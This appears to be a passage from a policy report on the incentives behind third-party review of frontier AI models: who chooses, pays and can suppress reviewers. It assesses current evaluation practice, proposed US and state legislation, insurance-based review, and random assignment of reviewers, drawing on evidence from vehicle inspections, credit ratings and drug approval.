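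Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. The government had increased the number of competitors in 13 areas. Using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, they compared the same vehicles and companies before and after a competitor arrived. The emissions pass rate at existing companies rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so they rejected about half as many cars.

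The increase was greatest when a company lost its monopoly, and further competitors added little. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had several stations to choose from. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competitors, despite clear signs of cheating there.

Pass rates started to rise at least two quarters before the new competitor opened. Companies knew about a year in advance that it was coming and may have wanted drivers to see them as lenient before it opened. Inspections also became 26 percent shorter, which could mean better service or less careful work.

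Air pollution rose by about 20 percent in areas with a new competitor. The government added competitors mainly where the number of vehicles had grown, so more traffic may explain part of the increase. The result for pass rates is more convincing because it comes from data on the same vehicles over time.

### Where this agrees with the ratings evidence

Like the ratings evidence from Japan and the more disputed evidence from Fitch's growth, the inspection studies indicate that competition can make reviewers more lenient when clients choose them. One objection to the Fitch evidence is that Fitch chose where to expand. The Chilean result is less open to this objection because the government chose which areas received a new competitor.

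The evidence from Chile also fits Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's prediction that one reviewer can work better than two, but the mechanism is different. In their model the harm comes mainly from shopping, whereas in Chile the existing companies changed their own decisions, which looks more like catering.

The effect may be smaller for ratings, because investors lose money on an inflated rating and so have some reason to punish the agency, while a driver whose dirty car passes bears almost none of the harm. In this respect, an emissions certificate is more like a rating that an insurer uses only to satisfy its regulator.

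Neither set of studies shows that having several reviewers is harmful if clients cannot choose between them. Barahona and colleagues favour giving each area to a single company, with companies competing for the contract but not for drivers. Where that is politically impossible, they suggest keeping several companies and assigning each driver to one. Drivers who wanted to switch would pay a tax or trade places with someone else.

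## How AI developers' reviewers are chosen and paid now

Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own outside reviewers, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. Developers also decide what reviewers may see and how long they have. Payment varies more, because some well-known reviewers refuse developers' money and others work for governments.

### Invitations, fees and access

METR, a Californian non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for these evaluations, though it accepts free use of the models and computing credits. It could still lose access by being strict. Its work depends on seeing new models early, and a developer that disliked its last report could choose not to invite it again.

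OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline on principle. It never makes payment depend on the result. This is better than the arrangement for mortgage securities, where a rating agency earned most of its fee only if it issued the rating. But an assessor that accepts the money still has a reason to want the next contract.

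The developer also controls how much a reviewer can find out. When Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it could read only summaries of the model's reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. Reviewers also often have little time. METR received OpenAI's o3 about three weeks before its release. Even a strict reviewer may miss a danger if it has little time or information, so a developer can get a mild report without choosing a lenient reviewer.

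What a reviewer can publish depends on its agreement with the developer. METR disclosed in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not needed such approval. A developer has good reasons to check a report for trade secrets or for instructions that would help someone misuse the model. But the right to approve a report could also let the developer soften or block criticism without readers knowing.

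Invited reviewers have published findings unwelcome to the developers who invited them. This suggests that an invitation does not guarantee a favorable report, but readers cannot see any reports that developers persuaded reviewers to change or drop.

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies funded by taxpayers, so a developer cannot threaten their income. But when both began, developers could choose whether to give them access to models. In 2024 the US institute, under its earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test new models before and after release. The UK institute said that year that it was not a regulator, did not aim to certify any system as safe, and left responsibility for release with the developer. Even without fees, a government that wants its own AI industry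 to succeed may have reasons to be lenient.

American developers may now have less freedom to refuse review. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill to require official approval before a release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

### An overall assessment of current practice

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Assessors don't need an invitation for this work, so the developer cannot choose or silence them. But these assessments rarely show how a developer ran its own tests, or whether it withheld unfavourable results.

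When developers do share confidential information with reviewers, they usually negotiate each contract individually, and the terms are rarely public. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Even a strict reviewer does little to protect the public if it can examine only one safeguard or finishes after the release.

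The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers can trust an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor has limited time, looks mainly at one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice. At the second level, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

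These levels describe how much the auditor can check, not how willing it is to find problems. A company could give generous access to an auditor that depends on its fees, so Brundage and colleagues treat independence separately. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships and staff to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

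Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo. They probably know these contracts better than outsiders, but their organisations could also gain from a larger market for audits. However, most of the recommendations on independence would restrict auditors, so they are hard to dismiss as self-interest.

### The review of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Anyone who downloaded the models could retrain them, so OpenAI would have learned little about the worst that could happen by testing only their original safeguards. It therefore trained the larger model as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems, and then tested it. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even this version did not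 reach the company's "High" capability level.

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft of the research paper and some unpublished details of the training and tests, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. According to the model card, the document OpenAI published with the models, the reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, and described the three urgent ones it had not followed. The changes it made included adding new training data and a new biology test.

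This was more open than much of the review described earlier. OpenAI published a list of urgent advice it had rejected, while a drug company that changes ethics boards doesn't have to disclose the first board's objections. METR also published its own summary of the review that October.

But OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided what they could see and whether to release the models. The reviewers commented on how OpenAI had tested the models, and the model card reports their recommendations but no vote on whether to release the models. A developer can accept most of a reviewer's advice and still be wrong on the point that matters. Because OpenAI could not recall the weights, acting on the remaining recommendations after the release would have been too late.

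### Six companies look for auditors

Outside review should become more common in the United States if AI companies keep to a recent agreement. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House, and in early December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance.

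The companies hire the auditors, so they choose who reviews them. The pledges are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that calls the accord nonbinding. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet looked at a model.

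The companies agreed to the deadline only four weeks before it was due. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that the supply of qualified auditors needed to grow quickly. Six large companies that all need an auditor within a month will probably turn to organisations they already know. Those organisations won't necessarily be lenient, but the short deadline leaves little time to compare candidates or negotiate terms that protect an auditor's independence.

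### Illinois, Connecticut and California

Lawmakers proposed many kinds of outside review in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals. The proposals differ in what they would do about each of a developer's powers over its reviewer.

Illinois went further than any other state. Its 2026 Act requires large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

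These rules address the more obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor cannot own shares in the developer, a tie similar to Novo Holdings' part-ownership of the ethics board company that reviewed its subsidiary's trials. A developer also cannot promise a bonus for a clean report. But the auditor will still want to be hired again the next year. If a yearly audit costs $1 million and the developer usually keeps an auditor for five years, a harsh report in the first year could cost the auditor $4 million in later fees. The developer would still have followed the payment rule, because it would have paid the first $1 million in full whatever the auditor found.

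Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. A more ambitious California bill, SB 813, was introduced in 2025 but failed. It would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

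That legal defence would have made a certificate valuable even if nobody believed it, as with the ratings in Opp, Opp and Harris's model. A developer worried about lawsuits would have had reason to seek one from the least demanding state-approved body. The state could have withdrawn a lax body's approval, so the outcome would have depended on how closely officials watched these bodies.

### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

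The most detailed American text is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members of each party, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee the same day.

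The bill would create two kinds of outside review. A compliance audit would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions were good enough. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
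| How often | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
| Payment tied to the result | Banned | No specific ban, but regulations must cover conflicts of interest |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously |

The largest developers would need both. An IVO's judgement matters more for safety, because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework, but that judgement is also much harder to check. The bill defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with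 a biological weapon.

Suppose a model would bring benefits of $2 billion, and the worst plausible accident would cost $100 billion. An IVO that puts the chance of the accident at 1 percent would calculate an expected loss of $1 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 4 percent would calculate an expected loss of $4 billion and fail it. Honest experts could easily differ by this much about an event that has never happened. A developer gains most from shopping for a reviewer when reviewers' estimates vary widely, as the earlier calculations showed, and IVOs' estimates would vary far more than readings from a factory chimney.

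### Who would choose the IVO

The bill would require a developer to "retain" a licensed IVO. Sections 3 to 5, which cover licensing, audits and IVO assessments, contain no rule for assigning reviewers to developers, changing them after a set period or protecting them from dismissal. The Under Secretary could perhaps add some of these rules by regulation, since the bill allows other rules that are reasonably necessary to oversee IVOs, but the bill does not require any of them.

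Each applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own tests, measures and methods. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and would also set minimum requirements for assessments, which should exclude the worst methods. IVOs could still differ above that minimum, and a developer could ask each one how it works before hiring one. Arrangers of mortgage securities did something similar when they used the rating agencies' free software to predict a rating.

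Dismissal would be somewhat more visible than it is with ethics boards. After every assessment, the developer would have to give the Under Secretary the IVO's name and contact details, so officials would notice if it replaced an IVO soon after a critical report. But the developer would not have to give a reason, and the bill does not let officials block the change.

Developers would have little choice of IVO at first, because their duty to hire one would begin one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on work. If only one IVO held a licence, they would have no choice at all. The bill seems intended to encourage a larger market, since it would require GAO to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to a "competitive and robust" market. The same reports would assess whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry and recommend changes.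 Competition and independence may conflict, given that Chilean inspection companies passed more cars after competitors arrived.

### Who would pay

The bill's rules for compliance audits resemble those in Illinois. A developer and its auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could pay for the audit only if the fee did not depend on the result. The section on IVOs does not repeat these bans, but it would require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs report their funding sources. An IVO would also have to check its staff and leaders for ties to the industry and, before getting a licence, show that it was independent.

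Disclosure of funding would be useful if officials acted on it. If an IVO reported that one developer supplied 60 percent of its income, officials would know which client it had the most reason not to offend. But if developers can choose their IVO and only a few of them are large enough to need one, most IVOs will depend heavily on one or two clients, even if they disclose everything. The bill does not limit the share of an IVO's income that may come from one client.

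The July text of the bill would already require large frontier developers to register every year and pay fees to the government to cover the cost of running the register. None of those fees would go to auditors or IVOs.

### Who could hide the verdict

The bill's strongest safeguards are against the suppression of findings. An IVO would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a finished report. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

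After a regular report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. The developer would receive this opinion and would have to include it in a report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original assessment. A developer could be tempted to present the opinion too favourably, but a material misrepresentation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, and officials could demand the supporting documents.

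Access would no longer depend on a private contract. Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to records, staff and systems, and IVOs would have to describe any material limits on that access in their reports. A developer that refused access would risk the same daily fine. The smallest developer covered by these rules would have revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would be a serious cost for it, but a developer with ten times that revenue might find it easier to bear.

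The public would see less than the government. Developers would have to publish each assessment within 30 days, but could remove trade secrets, security information and details of their methods for preventing risks. They would have to describe and justify what they had removed, and officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. The full reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so journalists could not use such requests to learn how an IVO had reviewed a particular model. The New York Times used them to learn which ethics boards had reviewed Novo Nordisk's trials.

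Sending reports to government also does not stop an IVO from discussing its likely findings with the developer before the report is written, and the July text does not forbid this. Some discussion is necessary because the developer may be able to correct a factual mistake. But a developer that disliked the likely findings could ask for changes or, with no rule against dismissal, hire another IVO.

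### What a lenient IVO would risk

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on several grounds, including a material change that compromises its independence from the AI industry, or a finding that a model it verified lacks adequate precautions. In the second case, the IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

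This would reward an honest warning, because an IVO that reported a problem would be safe even if the developer ignored it, but could lose every client at once if it kept quiet. Rating agencies faced no comparable threat before 2008, and many issuers kept hiring them after their mistakes became public.

The threat of losing a licence may be less severe in practice. If only three IVOs had licences and one lost its own, its clients would have to turn to the other two, which might not have enough staff. Officials who foresaw this might hesitate to revoke a licence. They would also have to learn of the IVO's mistake first. A model with poor precautions may cause no disaster for years, and a disaster may have too many causes for anyone to confidently blame the IVO.

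The Under Secretary could require an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", to check whether a developer had fixed a problem, or to monitor a significant change in risk. This could make mistakes easier to detect. Officials could use the power to have a different IVO repeat part of an assessment, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. But the bill does not require repeat assessments, and it does not specify that a different IVO must do them or who would choose it.

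Lawsuits would pose little threat to a licensed IVO, which would be immune from claims over losses caused by the catastrophic risks of the models it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's guidance could not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. Victims also could not demand internal documents before the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

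If a careless assessment let a model cause $5 billion of damage to computer systems but no injuries, nobody could sue the IVO under the exception. Section 5 forbids IVOs to make knowing misrepresentations but sets fines only for developers. Without damages, the earlier 1/n condition would apply, so an IVO with three equal clients would profit from refusing a favour only if granting it meant more than a one-in-three chance of losing its licence and clients.

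There is a reasonable case for some immunity. A single disaster could cost far more than a small assessor could pay or insure against, and a competent organisation might refuse to become an IVO if one honest mistake could bankrupt it. But the bill would protect careless IVOs as well as unlucky ones, and losing the licence would be the main penalty for carelessness.

### What would happen when a developer published its weights

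The bill covers open-weight releases. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change to a model's deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the model's weights. A developer that had offered a model only on its own servers would therefore need a new assessment if it published the weights.

The developer would have to publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would include the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework and the extent to which outsiders took part. Because the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day, copies might already be spreading by the time readers learned that no outsider had examined the model.

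The IVO would not have to approve the release either. It would submit a report at least every six months, and a developer could publish a model's weights between two reports. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment because of a substantial modification, but the bill refers to monitoring risks "after" such a modification, which would usually be too late for published weights.

Suppose a developer publishes weights on 1 March and its IVO discovers on 15 March that users can easily remove an important safeguard. The IVO would have to send a supplemental report by 22 March, and the developer would have to explain its response by 29 March. Although these deadlines are fast for an official process, anyone who wanted the weights would have had four weeks to copy them by then.

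The Secretary of Commerce could block a release with an emergency order. But the order requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, so someone would have to discover the danger in time.

### The revised bill and its rivals

Trahan produced a revised FRONTIER Act in late 2026, and the clearest change concerns state law. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, explained that the July bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version does not override stronger state laws. A state could therefore adopt a stricter rule, for example by choosing the auditor itself.

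The revision also lost its main Republican sponsor, Obernolte, at least for now. He was still talking with Trahan but had not formally joined the new bill. The new bill still relies on IVOs and contains no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, an IVO's own judgement matters more, and so does the developer's freedom to choose its IVO.

Two rival proposals would give the government a larger role. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and would involve IVOs in the evaluation. If developers could choose their IVO, they would be in much the same position as a drug company choosing an ethics board, because a favourable review would help them get permission to proceed. The official decision would add a check only if officials could recognise a poor assessment.

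The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before the companies released them or used them internally, and the models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Under this draft, developers could not choose a friendlier private firm to do the required tests, and an evaluator's career would not depend on a developer renewing a contract. But an official who works in the same company for years may come to share its assumptions, or hope for a job there at several times a government salary. Short and colleagues' finding about returning factory auditors is a reason for some caution about permanent placements.

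Delay is a more immediate difficulty. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would mostly keep the existing arrangements until July 2028. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

### Power over reviewers, and leniency

The contracts, policies and legal texts show that developers have considerable power over their reviewers, but not whether that power has made reviewers more lenient. Measuring that would require a comparison like the one in Gujarat, with two reviewers examining the same thing under different terms.

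Such a comparison would be hard to make with ordinary releases, because it could use only reviews of models that ought to fail. Suppose it needed about 60 reviews of each kind, like the test of ethics boards proposed earlier. If six developers each released five major models a year, and one model in ten ought to fail, there would be only three such models a year. Even if an invited reviewer and an assigned one both examined every model, the study would take 20 years.

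Researchers could get an answer sooner by training test models with a known hidden fault and asking both kinds of reviewer to assess them. They would have to disguise the models' source, because a reviewer who knew they came from researchers would have no reason to please a client.

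## Designs for AI release review, tested against the evidence

In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations urged the US Senate to make audits of AI models mandatory and independent, and to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They did not specify who should choose or pay the auditors. The main proposals for release review differ widely on both points.

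### Licensed reviewers that compete for clients

Policy Gradients traces the idea behind IVOs to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to achieve those outcomes. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reports that Connecticut's pilot lets a state department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help developers in court without fully protecting them.

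Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do, and that fixed technical rules would soon be out of date. Fathom, which takes no money from AI developers, wants competing verifiers to keep improving their methods and the government to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. Daniel King argues in Policy Gradients that developers will avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive.

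Developers have no such reason to avoid a lenient IVO. Competition on speed and price brought a customer to the bogus ethics board, so preventing leniency would depend mostly on the threat of losing the licence. That threat is weak if officials wait for real-world failures. Suppose a careless review leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster each year. Over five years, the chance that a disaster exposes the IVO is about 5 percent, far below the one-in-three chance that would make strictness more profitable for an IVO with three equal clients.

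Officials would therefore have to find bad reviews before they led to harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this defeats the purpose of the system. To police the verifiers, a public body would need enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that if the government could create such a body, it would have much less reason to hand verification to private firms.

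The objection about expertise is only partly right, because checking a sample of reviews takes fewer experts than doing all of them. Officials could also consult outside experts, and the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) provides for panels of them to advise on granting and revoking licences. The objection about independence is harder to answer. An official who revokes a licence has to tell a large developer that its approved model may be unsafe, and an expert panel cannot make that decision more welcome.

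Reputation is unlikely to make up for weak enforcement. In the legal literature that *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews, reputation fails for much the same reasons as in the economic models. These include hidden mistakes and dependence on a few clients, both of which would probably apply to IVOs.

Binding government standards, which ARI and the other groups requested, would help somewhat, because a precise standard leaves reviewers less to disagree about. But developers would still choose and pay their IVO.

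### Insurers as reviewers

Weil would let developers keep choosing and paying their reviewer but make the reviewer pay for its mistakes. The law would require each developer to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would do the work of an IVO: assess the developer's models and precautions, set a premium, and require the developer to fix any problems it found as a condition of coverage. The insurer could hire specialists or contract the assessment out to an independent firm. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay their claims. Neither task would require officials to judge whether a model is safe.

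Suppose a policy covers up to $2 billion of harm, and the true chance of a full claim is 2 percent a year. The insurer should expect to pay out $40 million a year. If it tries to please the developer by pricing the policy as though the chance were 1 percent, it will collect $20 million a year and lose an average of $20 million a year. An auditor paid $1 million to review the same release would keep its fee even if it underestimated the risk by as much.

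Developers could still shop for the lowest premium. If the fair price is $40 million and three honest insurers each estimate it with a typical error of $10 million, the lowest quote will average about $31.5 million. But an insurer that wins with a quote that is too low bears the loss, so insurers have a reason to learn to allow for this.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private safety certifier that supporters of IVOs also cite. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty electrical equipment caused fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the conflict of interest that Weil criticises. He argues that the arrangement works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might injure, so they want rigorous testing. Many victims of an AI accident would be neither the developer nor its customers. For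 example, a model that attacked another company's computers might not harm its user.

Car insurance is a closer comparison, since nearly every US state requires drivers to insure against harm to others. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys, but the insurer may have to pay for their injuries and so wants accurate ratings. However, car insurers can learn from a huge number of claims each year, while an insurer of frontier AI would have few and might take many years to discover that its prices were too low.

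Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks, including satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors, before they had a record of losses. They can charge more when they are uncertain, which would reward developers for making their models easier to evaluate. The nuclear example also shows the limits of private insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered only the first $60 million of damage from a reactor accident. The government promised up to another $500 million, and the law limited total liability to the combined $560 million.

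Before the 2008 crisis, however, the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on AAA tranches of CDOs and badly underestimated the risk, even though it had a great deal of its own money at stake. The US government had to rescue it. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, and wants insurers to have enough capital for the losses they cover.

The largest catastrophes are a more basic problem, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital has an expected loss of only $10 million, so it has reason to charge for just 1 percent of the total. Weil acknowledges that an AI catastrophe could cost as much as COVID-19 or more, and that no private insurer could pay for it. COVID-19 cost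 the United States an estimated $16 trillion. For such risks, he writes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Weil suggests several partial remedies. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and public officials would oversee the dangers that premiums leave out. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as reactor operators do under later versions of the nuclear law. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss. He also argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, mostly reduce catastrophic risk too.

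That last point is probably true of many precautions, but insurers would still demand too few of them. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and cuts expected losses by $10 million for the insurer and by $500 million for everyone else. Society would gain far more than the safeguard costs, but the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it.

Brundage and colleagues also think insurers have strong reasons to want accurate assessments, but they recommend no particular way of paying auditors because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Weil is one of that paper's many contributors, so it is not fully independent support for his proposal. Nobody has tested mandatory insurance as a way of reviewing frontier AI. It seems a promising addition for harms of a few billion dollars, but a poor way to decide whether a model might cause a catastrophe.

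### Government reviewers

If a taxpayer-funded government body reviewed models, developers would neither choose nor pay their reviewer. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that with only about five frontier developers, official assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. Governments also have classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that private assessors lack. But Khan warns that using these assets to evaluate models would require security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

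Staff numbers are a more immediate limit. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its US counterpart, CAISI, had substantially less. According to Policy Gradients, an early draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Private reviewers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI assessment, so moving the work to private firms would not by itself create more experts.

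The effect of a release review depends heavily on what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. Khan analysed a plan, published by OpenAI in June 2026, that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and CAISI has the staff to finish 20 on time. A third of the models would then come out before their evaluation was complete, and a developer with something to hide would have an incentive to submit its model when CAISI was busiest.

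Anthropic proposed a stricter system that month, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. But a regulator with too few staff can end up returning power to the company it reviews, as happened in aviation. The FAA delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees, an arrangement investigators criticised after two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

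Political pressure is harder to measure. Officials may want their own AI industry to succeed and fear blame for delaying a valuable product. Khan points out that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop some of its methods with the companies it evaluates. US law already requires public consultation on binding rules, and extending it to new standards would at least let others see and respond to what the companies had asked for.

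### Fees for a reviewer the developer cannot choose

The US drug-approval system charges companies for review but does not let them choose their reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays a fee when it asks the FDA to approve a new drug. The fee does not depend on the decision, the FDA's managers assign the reviewers, and the company cannot take its application to a more lenient agency. Fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

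Reviews became much faster after the law passed. In 2002 GAO reported that the median approval time for standard drug applications had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3.1 to 3.5 percent, a difference too small to mean much. The companies' money paid for more reviewers, so reviews may have sped up without becoming less careful.

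The deadlines that came with the fees may have done some harm. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later need serious safety warnings or leave the market than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI could do similar harm. It would put even more pressure on the reviewer, because a missed deadline would allow the release.

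Companies also kept some influence as a group. The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. The industry can use these negotiations to bargain for faster reviews, although no single company can punish a strict reviewer by withholding its fee. Congress could limit similar influence over AI review by making an AI levy permanent and setting it by a fixed formula, such as a share of each developer's spending on computing power.

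A levy does not stop a developer from hiding a verdict either. For most of the system's history, the FDA did not publish its letters refusing to approve drugs, so investors and doctors often learned only what the company chose to reveal. The agency began publishing large batches of these letters in 2025.

### Drawing reviewers from a pool

A levy can also fund private reviewers. Suppose six developers each submit five major models a year, and four organisations are qualified to do the 30 reviews. For each model, an administrator first excludes any reviewer with a conflict of interest. If reviewer A recently did paid consulting for the developer, and reviewer B has just hired the developer's former head of safety, only C and D remain. The administrator picks one of them at random, and the developer cannot refuse the choice. The administrator then pays the reviewer a flat fee from the pooled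 levy.

After the reviewer has submitted its report, a second draw selects one review in four for a back-check by another organisation without a conflict. A reviewer that is always lenient has a 0.75 chance of avoiding a back-check each time. Over eight reviews, its chance of avoiding one altogether is

0.75⁸ = 0.10

so there is a 90 percent chance of at least one back-check. With 30 reviews shared among four organisations, each would reach eight reviews in about 13 months.

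The cost would be modest for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a fairly thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million each, 30 reviews and seven or eight back-checks would cost about $37.5 million a year, or $6.25 million per developer. The smallest company that would need an IVO under the July FRONTIER text takes in that much in less than a day and a half.

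This design has the best experimental support, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks made up most of the package that cut false pollution reports in Gujarat by about four fifths. But with only four reviewers, two that regularly checked each other might agree to be lenient. CAISI could do the back-checks instead. It would need capacity for only a quarter of the reviews, and private reviewers could not trade favours over back-checks.

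Excluding reviewers with conflicts could also give developers back some of their choice. Suppose A is lenient and B, C and D are strict. A developer with no conflicts has a 25 percent chance of drawing A. If it first gives B and C small consulting contracts, the administrator must exclude them, and the chance of drawing A rises to 50 percent. A pool therefore needs to bar reviewers from taking other work from any developer they might review.

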